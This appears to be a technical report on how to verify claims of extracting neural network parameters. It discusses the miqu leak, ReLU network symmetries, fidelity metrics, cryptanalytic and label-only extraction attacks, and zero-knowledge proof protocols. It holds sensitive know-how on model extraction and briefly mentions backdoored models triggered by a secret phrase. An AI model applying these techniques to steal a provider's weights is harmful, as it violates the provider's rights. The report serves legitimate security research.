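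Users also tested miqu. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, the Hugging Face page for a recompressed copy, includes benchmark results dated 29 January and already labelled "Mistral_Medium", the name of a stronger model that Mistral had not released openly. The page also lists miqu's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as below 4. That was close to the score of Meta's open model Llama 2 70B, while CodeLlama 70B, another model built on Llama 2, scored about 5.5. The page concludes that miqu behaved like a fine-tuned Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most community tests and beat Mistral Medium in some.

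The users mostly compared benchmark scores and formats. Scores are poor evidence that two models are the same, because unrelated models can perform equally well. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder describes anyone sending the same prompts to miqu and a Mistral model and measuring how closely the answers agreed. As Finlayson told the students, "Similarity is not provenance," so even close agreement would not have been conclusive. Models with similar designs and training data can behave alike without any copying.

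Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded on 31 January, about three days after the files appeared. In a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces, he wrote that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. So the users were right about the company, and the perplexity had correctly indicated Llama 2. But Mensch did not say that miqu was Mistral Medium, although the label in the benchmark results identified it as that model.

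Releasing the parameters did not by itself establish that miqu was Mistral's model. Outsiders could run miqu, but they had no confirmed copy of Mistral's old model to compare it with. Mistral could compare the files with its own copy or look for its watermark, though Mensch's post does not explain how the company recognised the model. The release made it risky for Mistral to falsely deny that the model was its own, because it had given the model to several customers, any of whom could have compared the public files with their own.

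It also made part of Mensch's account permanently checkable. Llama 2's parameters are public, and Finlayson's lecture cites research showing that the directions of a model's weights change little during further training, so anyone can still test whether miqu descends from Llama 2 without asking Mistral. The comparison can't show that Mistral did the retraining, or how the files got out. The public has only Mensch's word that they leaked through a careless customer, and the files and benchmark scores would have been the same if Miqu Dev had claimed to have extracted the parameters through an API.

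This evidence was available only because the model itself had become public. VentureBeat reported that Mensch didn't demand the removal of the files, but left a comment that the poster "might consider attribution". Removal would have achieved little, because someone had already converted the files back to a full-precision format. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* also describes a larger model that another user made by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of those layers.

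Finlayson and colleagues published one approximate number about OpenAI's model, which revealed much less than miqu did. But the public could no longer check that number cheaply by the time the paper appeared, while people can examine miqu for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Proving an extraction without publishing the parameters requires evidence that people can keep checking, as they can with miqu, but that reveals as little as the estimate did.

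### What saved query logs are worth

A researcher who queried a model before the provider changed its API may still have a log of the answers. Publishing it would let others redo the analysis and help catch honest mistakes.

Anyone with the team's data could test whether the hidden dimension is 4,096 or 4,608, without querying OpenAI, by recomputing the singular values on a random subset of the outputs. If the dimension is 4,096 and 504 of 6,000 outputs were faulty, a random 5,000 would include about 420 faulty ones, and the drop in the singular values would move from 4,600 to about 4,516. If the dimension is 4,608, the drop would stay where it was. This test is the report's own and does not come from a published source.

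An unauthenticated log offers very little protection against a dishonest researcher, because nothing in it shows that OpenAI's servers produced it. A forger can pick a hidden dimension h, fill a matrix of h columns with random numbers, multiply it by several thousand random vectors and convert the results to logprobs. The singular values will then drop at the chosen dimension.

If the researcher had published a salted hash of the log before 3 March 2024, the hash would show that the log existed while the API still allowed the measurement. The researcher could still have invented the data, but only at a time when others could have exposed the fraud by running the queries themselves.

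A second log from an unconnected person would be much better evidence. A checker could combine the logit vectors from both logs, side by side, in one matrix. If the vectors came from the same output matrix, they share a column space and the combined matrix still has rank h. If two people had invented their logs separately, the rank would be about 2h, even if they had chosen the same h. This check is also not taken from any source, and it depends on showing that the two people worked separately. Carlini's team could not supply the second log for gpt-3.5-turbo because it had deleted its data.

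A real model's logit vectors lie on an ellipsoid, which the random vectors in a crude forgery would miss. Testing a log this way requires knowing the ellipsoid, so in practice only OpenAI or an examiner it trusts can do it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that finding gpt-3.5-turbo's ellipsoid through the API would take 10.8 million outputs and cost about $150,000, followed by a computation that they consider infeasible for models of that size. An outsider would therefore find it very hard to fake a log that passes. A log that passed could still have come from leaked parameters, unless OpenAI had a record of the queries. If OpenAI had signed its answers when it sent them, the researcher could show that they were genuine without the company's help.

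## When a recovered copy counts as the same model

Anyone who claims to have recovered a whole network needs a rule for deciding whether the copy is close enough to the original. The alignment error served this purpose for OpenAI's output matrices, but it covers only one layer. Researchers have defined rules for whole networks most exactly by working with small networks. They train a network, attack it as an outsider would, and then inspect its parameters to see how well the attack worked.

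### Different parameters, same outputs

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer adds up the results with weights of its own. The smallest example has one input and one neuron:

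f(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x − 6).

Its parameters are 3, −6 and 2. Now compare

g(x) = 6 · ReLU(x − 2),

whose parameters are 1, −2 and 6. Both functions are zero until x reaches 2, and then rise by 6 for every unit of x. They are equal everywhere, so no query can tell them apart. The reason is that ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. Dividing a neuron's weights and bias by c, and multiplying the weight on its output by c, changes nothing that a customer can see.

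The Euclidean distance between the two sets of parameters would be misleading here. (3, −6, 2) and (1, −2, 6) are 6 apart, even though both give the function 2 · ReLU(3x − 6). The parameters (3, −6, −2) are only 4 away from (3, −6, 2), but they give −2 · ReLU(3x − 6), whose outputs have the opposite sign.

Reordering the neurons in a layer is the other common symmetry, and a layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) calls two networks isomorphic if they have different parameters but the same outputs, and attackers aim to recover any network that is isomorphic to the target. Even the number of parameters can differ, because one can add a neuron that never contributes to the output, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues note in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019).

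A fair comparison therefore has to undo these symmetries first. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) pairs each recovered neuron with the true neuron it most resembles and rescales it before subtracting one from the other. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses a standard form in which every neuron's weight vector has length 1. In that form, f and g both become 6 · ReLU(x − 2).

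Alignment can still fail on a correct copy. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found networks whose outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but at most one input in a billion, although their procedure could not line up the weights. They suspect that ReLU networks have more symmetries than reordering and rescaling. It is easy to construct one:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x).

Both sides of the equation are 0 for negative x, rise to 1 at x = 1, and stay there. But the input weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, and no reordering or positive rescaling can change those signs. A failed alignment therefore doesn't show that two networks are different, although a successful one is strong evidence that they are the same.

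### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues introduced the distinction between accuracy (giving the right answers) and fidelity (giving the target's answers, mistakes included). They measure fidelity as the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target agree, so it depends on which inputs are tested. Functional equivalence, the strictest goal that queries alone can reach, requires the copy to match the target's output on every possible input.

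Because computers round their results, even a very good copy rarely matches every digit. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore define two models f and g as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from S.

Here ε is the largest difference that counts as a match, and δ is the largest share of inputs in S on which the difference may exceed ε. A claim of equivalence means little unless it specifies ε, δ and S.

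For δ = 10⁻⁹, the researchers ran both networks on a billion random inputs. Sampling can never establish δ = 0, which covers every input. Nobody expects to find a fast method that always works, even for a verifier with both sets of weights, because Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing two networks for exact equivalence is NP-hard. Such a verifier can, however, align the weights and calculate, layer by layer, the most the networks' outputs could differ.

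For one network with 1,110 parameters, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov report an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when they allow exceptions for one input in a billion. Their bound for all inputs is about 9 × 10⁻⁸, some 300 times larger. Part of that gap may exist because the bound is loose, but testing a billion inputs could not have established whether it does.

Attackers who see only the target's final label, such as "dog" or "cat", need another definition. Ito and colleagues call two classifiers ε-functionally equivalent if they give the same label with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. This is essentially fidelity, and it is a much weaker standard than the 2020 definition with nearly the same name. Here ε is a share of inputs, as δ was before, and the underlying scores may differ by any amount. For example, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number,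 or adding the same quantity to each, leaves every label unchanged. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) stays closer to the 2020 definition by comparing the outputs themselves, up to an unknown positive factor c.

### How an imitation can pass

Distillation trains a new model on the target's answers and recovers none of the target's parameters. The new model may still give the same answers as the target very often.

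Jagielski and colleagues trained imitations of a classifier that reads house numbers from photographs with 97.36 percent accuracy. An imitation trained with the target's labels for just 250 images agreed with the target on 96.38 percent of the test images. With 4,000 labels, agreement rose to 97.61 percent. Most of this agreement follows from both models being accurate. The imitation trained with 4,000 labels was 97.07 percent accurate, so it and the target must agree on at least 94.4 percent of the test images, even if they never make a mistake on the same one.

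A model can score high on fidelity without any contact with the target. In one experiment, the target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. An imitation trained on the target's answers reached 96.24 percent fidelity, by a lenient measure based on each model's five most likely labels. A model of the same design, trained on the same images as the imitation but with their public labels instead of the target's answers, reached 95.11 percent. A verifier who set the threshold at 95 percent would have passed someone who had never queried the target.

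Ordinary test images make imitations look better than they are, because both models have learned to get such images right. In another experiment, the same researchers trained imitations of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, using the target's own training images. In some runs they also reused the target's random starting weights and the random order in which it had seen the images. Agreement with the target depended heavily on what they tested:

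| Test inputs | Same random choices as the target | Different random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to mislead the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

A network with the target's actual parameters would score close to 100 percent in every row. It would beat the imitations by about 6 points on ordinary images and by at least 34 on random pixels. To tell a copy from an imitation, a verifier should therefore include inputs on which training would not make an imitation agree with the target. For a language model, strings of random tokens might work, though this is an untested suggestion.

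Testing on random inputs can also miss differences between a model and its copy. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero on almost every input. With pixels that take 256 values, a network 30 neurons wide can have a nonzero output on fewer than one input in 10²⁴. A copy that always outputs zero would pass any random test that is practical to run. A model trained to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase has much the same structure.

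Conversely, a copy can have almost all the right parameters and still behave badly. When the same team recovered weights directly, about one measurement in 10,000 went wrong and gave an incorrect value for a single weight. That error also made the neuron's bias wrong, which affects every input. The worst copy of a network with 128 hidden neurons agreed with its target only 80 percent of the time. Keeping the recovered first-layer weights and retraining the rest raised agreement to 99.75 percent. One bad weight would barely change the average error over all parameters, so a verifier should also check the largest error.

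### How attackers recover a small network

The attacks on ReLU networks exploit the corners in their outputs. The graph of 2 · ReLU(3x − 6) is flat up to x = 2 and has a slope of 6 after that. An attacker can find the corner by querying ever closer points on either side, and then measure the change in slope. The corner's position gives the ratio of bias to weight, and the change in slope gives the product 2 × 3. The attacker can't tell from the outputs how the 6 splits into two factors, because of the rescaling symmetry.

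When the network has many inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each one, which gives the ratios between the neuron's weights. The attacker must then find out on which side of the corner the neuron is active. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, a layer of neurons between the input and the output. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the attack to several hidden layers and made it far more precise. Both attacks needed the target's raw scores, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, because they find the corners and slopes from tiny differences between outputs.

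If the target returns only labels, the attacker has to work from the boundary between two labels, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The first such attack, from 2024, needed twice as many queries for each additional neuron. For 784 inputs and 64 neurons, its formula gives more than 10²² queries. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reduced this to about 5 billion on networks of that size trained to classify digits or clothing. They describe their attack as the first label-only attack to recover trained deep networks from start to finish without access to their internals. An earlier demonstration used an artificial network whose makers set its weight vectors at right angles to each other, which made the hardest step much easier.

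Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied a design closer to that of language models. A transformer alternates between attention, which combines information from different positions, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Feed-forward blocks often use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so there are no corners to find. They measured how the output curves instead. Each neuron contributes to the curvature along its own direction, and they separated these directions by combining 16 measurements. They attacked single blocks inside small image classifiers.

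The table gives the main results, with powers of two converted to rounded figures. The parameter counts in the last three rows follow from the layer sizes.

| Attack | Target | Parameters | What the attacker sees | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 hidden layer | 100,000 | 64-bit scores | 1.2 million | same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 hidden layer | 100,480 | one 64-bit score | 3 million | output error at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ on any input |
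| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 2 hidden layers | 4,020 | one 64-bit score | 370,000 | output error at most 7 × 10⁻¹³ on any input |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 hidden layers | 13,546 | label only, from high-precision arithmetic | 5.3 billion | same label on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 hidden layers | 14,090 | label only, from high-precision arithmetic | 106 billion | same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) of random inputs |
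| Hasan and Vassilev | 1 feed-forward block | 16,576 | unrounded output of the block | 20,193 | whole classifier gives the same label on 93% or 95% of images |

The agreement figures in the last column are not comparable, and for two of the attacks the recovered weights are better evidence. In the networks of Ito and colleagues, the weights of every recovered hidden neuron, scaled to length 1, were within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones. The attack missed only neurons that were never active or active on at most 1 percent of random inputs. Those missing neurons, along with numerical errors, may explain why one copy disagreed with its target on 1.5 percent of inputs.

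Hasan and Vassilev recovered directions with an average cosine of 0.92 or 0.94 to the true ones, depending on which smooth function the block used. A perfect match would have a cosine of 1, and 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. This is much less accurate than the label-only result. They then fitted the block's remaining parameters to 12,000 of the block's outputs and put it back into the original classifier. The agreement of 93 or 95 percent was therefore measured on a classifier that was still the target's own apart from that block. They warn that such agreement does not show that anyone has recovered the parameters.

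Attention would need its own comparison. In the basic design, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other to cancel it leaves that product unchanged, so a verifier should compare the products rather than the separate matrices.

### Unknown designs and defended networks

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the target has and how wide they are. Two papers from September 2026 remove this assumption. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try a width of 1 for each layer, then 2, then 3, and so on. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. The method requires the target's raw outputs, and they tested it from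 start to finish on deep ReLU networks.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. The positions of the nonzero weights reveal the size of the patches and the distance between them. The method found the exact design of every network tested, whether the attacker saw raw scores or only labels.

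Recovering the model's design makes an extraction claim more convincing, because an imitator doesn't need to get the design right. But publishing the design as evidence may reveal something the provider wants to keep secret.

A defence called TraintoDefend can complicate the comparison by training a network so that some of its neurons have similar weights. Existing attacks confused these neurons with one another. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the attack groups its measurements and recovered the protected first layer of all six networks they tried, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. A verifier who uses a loose tolerance could make the same mistake as the earlier attacks and accept a copy of one neuron as a copy of another that is nearly alike. The tolerance therefore has to be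 smaller than the distance between the target's own neurons.

### Where production models differ

None of these results provides a way to extract a current language model. The networks in the table have at most about 100,000 parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The label-only attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter on the smaller of its two designs.

Transformers present obstacles besides size. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called ReLU the one assumption fundamental to their method, and many transformers use smooth activation functions instead. The attack on smooth blocks requires feeding chosen numbers directly into a block and reading its output, but an API accepts and returns text. The attacks on ReLU networks also require changing inputs by tiny amounts, which a customer cannot do with a language model's tokens.

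Numerical precision is a further problem. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) note in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that query-based attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and do not apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they studied. In the 16-bit format they describe, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so an error of 10⁻⁸ would have no meaning. They simulated an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption. Rounding often made different candidate weights produce the same sum, so even perfect measurements could not identify the right one. Getting a copy that performed about as well took far fewer measurements than recovering the exact weights.

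Rounding a model's answers is a weaker defence than using low precision inside the model. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that overcomes rounded outputs by comparing points that are further apart.

When a production model uses low precision, a verifier may be unable to tell slightly different parameters apart by queries, even after allowing for every known symmetry. It makes no sense to demand a closer match than the target's number format can express.

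### Choosing a criterion and a threshold

The criterion should follow from what the prover claims to have. The table gives a criterion for each size of claim, along with the score that someone without the provider's parameters might get. This pairing of criteria with claims is a proposal based on the results above, not an established standard.

| Claim | Criterion | What a false claim could score |
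|---|---|---|
| One fact, such as the hidden dimension | the number is correct | the chance of guessing it from the usual values |
| One layer | small error after alignment, on average and at worst | the error of a random layer, or of a related public model, after the same alignment |
| A working copy | (ε, δ)-functional equivalence on stated inputs, including unusual ones | the agreement of a good imitation on the same inputs |
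| A bit-exact copy | identical file fingerprints | practically nothing |

The table omits accuracy because accuracy doesn't show whose model a copy came from. If the API returns only labels, agreement on labels can support a claim to a working copy, but it is weaker evidence than agreement on scores. If the verifier has the provider's weights, comparing aligned parameters gives better evidence than either, since it can bound the difference in outputs even on untested inputs.

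The chance score is often higher than one would expect, because alignment maximizes the resemblance between the copy and the original. For example, two random directions in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.1, but Hasan and Vassilev's scoring pairs 128 recovered directions with 128 true ones to give the highest average. By a rough calculation that is not in their paper, this would raise the score for random guesses to about 0.3. Their score of 0.92 is far above that, so the attack certainly found something real. However, a verifier who used zero as the baseline would overrate a score of 0.4.

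Random guesses are the weakest baseline for judging a recovered copy. Mistral trained the leaked miqu model from Llama 2, which is public, so someone who had never seen miqu could have submitted Llama 2 and matched many of miqu's weights closely. If the target may have been trained from a public model, the recovered parameters have to be closer to the target than that public model is. Similarly, if the test is agreement on outputs, the recovered copy has to agree with the target more closely than the best imitation that someone could train on the provider's answers.

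The threshold also has an upper limit, set by how closely the provider's model reproduces its own answers. OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to the same query in 2024, so even the true parameters would have failed a test that required identical answers. A verifier can measure this variation by sending the same inputs to the provider's model twice. The threshold must be below the resulting level of agreement and above the best imitation's score. In the clothing experiment, a threshold of 95 percent would leave a margin of about 29 points over the best imitation on random pixels, but only about 1 point on ordinary images, where a slightly better imitation would pass.

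## Proving closeness to weights the provider has committed to

The alignment error shows whether a recovered layer is correct, but only someone with the provider's weights can compute it. If the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, that fixes the values a recovered copy must match. The most direct proposal is for the prover to show, in zero knowledge, that a hidden copy is close to the committed weights. Outsiders could then check the proof without seeing either set of weights. However, the prover can't produce such a proof alone, except in one unusual case.

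### Why the prover needs the provider

Suppose the provider has used a random number ρ to make a commitment C to its output matrix W, and the prover has recovered a matrix W′. The prover wants to show that C is a commitment to a matrix within some distance of W′. The witness must include W and ρ as well as W′, because nothing else connects W′ to C. Knowledge soundness, as Luck and colleagues define it, means that anyone who convinces the verifier has the whole witness. The prover doesn't have it, because it has only an approximation of W and has never seen ρ.

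A better proof system would not remove this obstacle. If people could use C to check whether a guess at W was nearly right, C would leak information about W, which a hiding commitment must not do. Even with a perfect copy of W, the prover would still lack ρ.

### Exact copies and unsalted hashes

The exception is a bit-exact copy of a file whose unsalted hash the provider has published. An unsalted hash has no ρ, so someone with an identical file can prove in zero knowledge that they know a file with the published hash, without the provider's cooperation.

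The prover may not need to run the whole file through the proof. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models, describes a 32-byte commitment to 140 gigabytes of weights. It splits the file into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes pairs of those hashes together until one hash, the root, is left. Showing that a block belongs to the file requires only that block and about 25 hashes. This report therefore suggests that a verifier could pick 1,000 blocks at random and ask the prover to show, in zero knowledge, that they know each one. Someone with 99 percent of the blocks would pass about once in 23,000 attempts, and the proof would cover 4 megabytes of weights instead of 140 gigabytes.

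A prover who has only one exact layer could not use such a root, because the connecting hashes depend on the rest of the file. Having the provider commit to each layer separately would help. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a way to check computations on public models, with a trusted registrar fixing a separate commitment for every table of weights.

The harder problem is getting an exact copy through an API. The 2024 attack recovers W only up to an unknown h × h matrix G, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that low-precision storage might reveal G. A small example shows why. Suppose W has a single column, (3, −2, 5, 7), stored in 4 bits, which allow the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The attack returns this column multiplied by an unknown number, say

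(1.11, −0.74, 1.85, 2.59).

Dividing by 0.37 gives whole numbers in the permitted range. Dividing by 0.185 also gives whole numbers, but they include 10 and 14, which are too large. Only 0.37 and −0.37 work, so the attacker has recovered the column, except for its sign.

With 2,048 columns, the attacker must find combinations of all the recovered columns in which every entry is a permitted value, and there are far too many combinations to try. Carlini and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard in general and that similar problems underlie a class of public-key cryptography.

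The recovered weights may also be too imprecise to reproduce the provider's hash. If the largest entries of W were about 0.1, neighbouring 8-bit values would be about 0.0008 apart. The recovered matrix for OpenAI's babbage had a typical error of 0.0007, so rounding each entry to the nearest permitted value would get more than half of them wrong. One wrong entry among 100 million changes the hash. The order of the columns would also remain unknown.

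Proving knowledge of a hashed file is therefore more useful to someone who stole the file than to someone who extracted the model. This gives providers a reason not to publish unsalted hashes, because a thief could use one to convince buyers that a stolen file is genuine.

### Proofs of closeness for trained models

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, gives a way to prove closeness to weights that the prover doesn't know, although for another purpose. The method proves that a hidden model lies within a stated distance of the best possible model for its training data, even though nobody can compute that best model exactly.

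Take a model with one parameter θ and the training loss 2(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. The slope of the loss is 4(θ − 3), so at θ = 3.01 it is 0.04. Someone who knew only that slope, and that the slope changes by at least 4 for each unit of θ, could conclude that the minimum is at most 0.04 / 4 = 0.01 away. They would not need to know where it is. For many parameters, the same reasoning gives

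‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖ / m,

where θ* is the best model, ∇L is the slope of the loss in every direction, and m is the least rate at which the slope changes. In general m is unknown. But many training methods add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to discourage large parameters, and this guarantees that m is at least λ. The prover can therefore use λ instead.

Tan and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with five datasets. They proved distances below 0.01 in every case, taking between 13 minutes and almost five hours.

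The method works because the prover has the training data, which determines the best model. An extractor has nothing that determines the contents of the provider's commitment. The method also needs a convex loss, which has no false minimum where training could get stuck, and the loss in the usual training of large neural networks is not convex. If a provider's model were the best model for data that the prover also had, the prover could show closeness without help. But anyone with the data could have trained that model, so the proof would not be evidence of extraction.

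Two of the techniques do carry over. A prover can show that a distance is below some limit without proving its exact value. The prover can also round every intermediate result in the unfavourable direction, so that limited precision can only increase the proven distance.

### A random probe for one layer

With the provider's help, a prover can establish closeness for a single layer. The protocol below is original to this report. It assumes the provider has already published a commitment C to its output matrix W, which has l rows and h columns.

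1. The prover publishes a commitment to the recovered matrix W′.
2. A public source of randomness supplies a vector r of h independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
3. The provider computes w = W · r and publishes w, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the matrix in C.
4. The prover finds the vector a that brings W′ · a as close as possible to w. The prover then proves in zero knowledge that the squared distance ‖W′ · a − w‖² is below an agreed limit and that W′ is the committed matrix.

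If W′ has the same column space as W, some combination of the columns of W′ equals w for any r, but no combination comes close if W′ is unrelated to W. The unknown matrix G doesn't matter, because multiplying W′ by an invertible matrix leaves its column space unchanged.

The prover must commit to W′ before learning w. Otherwise, a cheating prover could include w as a column of W′ and match it exactly. The rules must also limit the number of columns, because a matrix with as many independent columns as rows can produce any vector. The prover does not have to show that a is the best choice, since any a that meets the distance limit proves that w is at least that close.

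It is safer to take r from a public source that neither side controls, because a prover who picks the randomness can exploit it. Tan and colleagues show that by training a model with 1,000 different random seeds, a dishonest trainer could reverse up to 13.5 percent of the model's confident predictions, and then truthfully prove that it had trained the model with the chosen seed. Such a search is harder in the probe, because neither side can try out values of r in private. The result depends on both W and W′, and each side has only one of them.

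Both zero-knowledge proofs involve multiplying a committed matrix by a vector, which existing systems can do. *Provable Watermark Extraction*, by Bagad, Domb and colleagues, uses a standard technique called sumcheck for such products to help prove that an image contains a watermark without revealing the detector network. Wang describes a method that lets the prover reuse part of the proof for a weight matrix in later multiplications, which would reduce the work needed for repeated probes. The proof must also show that the weights in the calculation are the committed ones. Otherwise, someone could do the calculation with one matrix and attach the result to a commitment to another. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for services that score AI answers with a private model, checks each weight value it uses against a registered commitment.

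Large numbers are a further risk because these proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so an enormous number can wrap around and look small. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, relies on every weight lying between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for a public model, but a closed model would need a separate proof of it, made once for each release. The probe would need similar limits on W, W′ and a.

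### What the residual measures

The squared distance in step 4 is called the squared residual, and its average over random choices of r has a simple meaning. Let A be the h × h matrix that best aligns W′ with W, and let E = W − W′ · A be the error that remains. The best choice of a is then A · r, which leaves

w − W′ · a = W · r − W′ · A · r = E · r.

Each entry of E · r is one row of E multiplied by r. For a row (0.3, 0.4), the squared entry is

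(0.3r₁ + 0.4r₂)² = 0.09r₁² + 0.24r₁r₂ + 0.16r₂².

The average of r₁² is 1, as is that of r₂², while the average of r₁r₂ is 0 because the two numbers are independent. The average of the whole expression is therefore 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the sum of the squared entries in the row. Adding up all the rows gives

average of ‖E · r‖² = sum of all squared entries of E = l · h · (alignment error)².

So one random probe estimates the alignment error that Carlini and colleagues calculated from the full matrices.

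For babbage, h is 2,048 and the alignment error is 7 × 10⁻⁴. Carlini and colleagues don't give babbage's vocabulary size, but GPT-2, which has almost the same architecture, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The reported number of queries, fewer than 40 million, is consistent with that size. At four logits per query, collecting 2,048 complete logit vectors takes about 26 million queries with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 51 million with one of 100,000.

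With 50,257 tokens, W has about 103 million entries, and the expected squared residual is

50,257 × 2,048 × (7 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 50.

An unrelated matrix would do far worse, because 2,048 random columns in a space of 50,257 dimensions account for only h/l, or about 4 percent, of the squared length of any given vector. If the entries of W have a typical size of 0.02, the error that Carlini and colleagues give for a random matrix on open models, the squared length of w is about 41,000 on average. An unrelated matrix would leave roughly 40,000 of that unexplained, about 800 times the residual of the recovered matrix.

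Outsiders don't know the typical size of babbage's entries, so it is better to state the limit as a share of the squared length of w. The recovered matrix would leave about 0.1 percent of that squared length unexplained and an unrelated matrix about 96 percent, so a limit of 1 percent easily separates them. Ordinary numerical precision is enough for this test. A typical entry of w would be about 0.9, and the recovered matrix would miss it by about 0.03. Tan and colleagues use a number format with 24 binary digits after the point, in which rounding the 2,048 products behind each entry adds an error of at most about 0.0001.

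The limit should also rule out the output matrix of a related public model. Once the provider has published w, anyone can calculate the residual left after fitting w with the output matrix of GPT-2, or of any other public model with the same vocabulary. The limit should be well below the smallest of these residuals. Before the provider reveals w, the parties could agree on a rule for setting the limit, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

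### How many probes to use

One probe is enough when the error is spread evenly. The squared residual for a matrix like the one recovered from babbage would then vary by only about 3 percent between draws, so nearly every draw would give a figure between 45 and 55.

But the error may lie mostly in one direction that the attack missed. Suppose that W′ matches W except in that direction, which accounts for 10 percent of the sum of squared entries in W. The residual then depends on one random number, the component of r along that direction. In about one draw in four, this component is so small that the residual falls below the 1 percent limit and the copy passes. The chance that it passes ten independent draws is less than one in a million.

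More draws do not help detect a missing direction that accounts for very little of W. If 2,048 directions accounted for equal shares, a copy could lack 20 of them and still leave less than 1 percent unexplained on average. The attack on GPT-2 Small missed 11 weak directions. A copy with these gaps is still strong evidence of extraction, but a verifier who wants a nearly complete matrix needs a tighter limit.

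### What each probe gives away

Publishing w reveals little more than the API used to reveal when it returned one full logit vector, because a logit vector is also a combination of the columns of W. At the price of the 2024 attack on babbage, one such vector cost about half a cent.

Unlike the API, which does not show the hidden vector behind a logit vector, here r is public. Anyone who collected 2,048 probes could solve for W itself, including the part that API queries can't determine. A claim that uses ten probes provides less than half a percent of what this requires, but about 205 such claims would give away the entire layer. The provider cannot reuse an old r to avoid this, because later provers could put the published w into their matrices.

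False claims also count towards this total. Someone who has extracted nothing can commit to random numbers, receive ten probes, fail the test and try again under another name. The provider would need to limit the number of claims, perhaps by charging for them or by requiring an examiner's approval.

The prover reveals almost nothing. The public learns that the committed matrix met the limit, and the provider does not see W′.

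### Keeping the hidden dimension secret

In its simplest form, the protocol discloses h, because r has h entries. This is the very number that OpenAI wanted withheld for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Existing proof systems for language models generally don't try to hide such facts. Gong and colleagues describe a standard arrangement in which the number of layers and their widths are public and only the weights are secret. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* includes the dimensions in the model's public identifier. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that their proofs reveal a model's general architecture. They suggest that future work could hide some of it, such as the number of layers, by making the proofs larger.

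Padding would hide the matrix's width. The parties agree on a maximum width, say 8,192, and the provider fills out its matrix with columns of zeros. The prover pads W′ in the same way. The random vector then has 8,192 entries, but only the first h affect the result. Since the matrices are hidden, nobody can see where the zeros begin. The proofs take four times as many multiplications as they would for babbage's actual width.

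Padding makes the test slightly easier to cheat, because a dishonest prover can fill all 8,192 columns with useful numbers. A random matrix of that width would explain about 16 percent of w instead of 4 percent, but the unexplained 84 percent would still be far above the limit.

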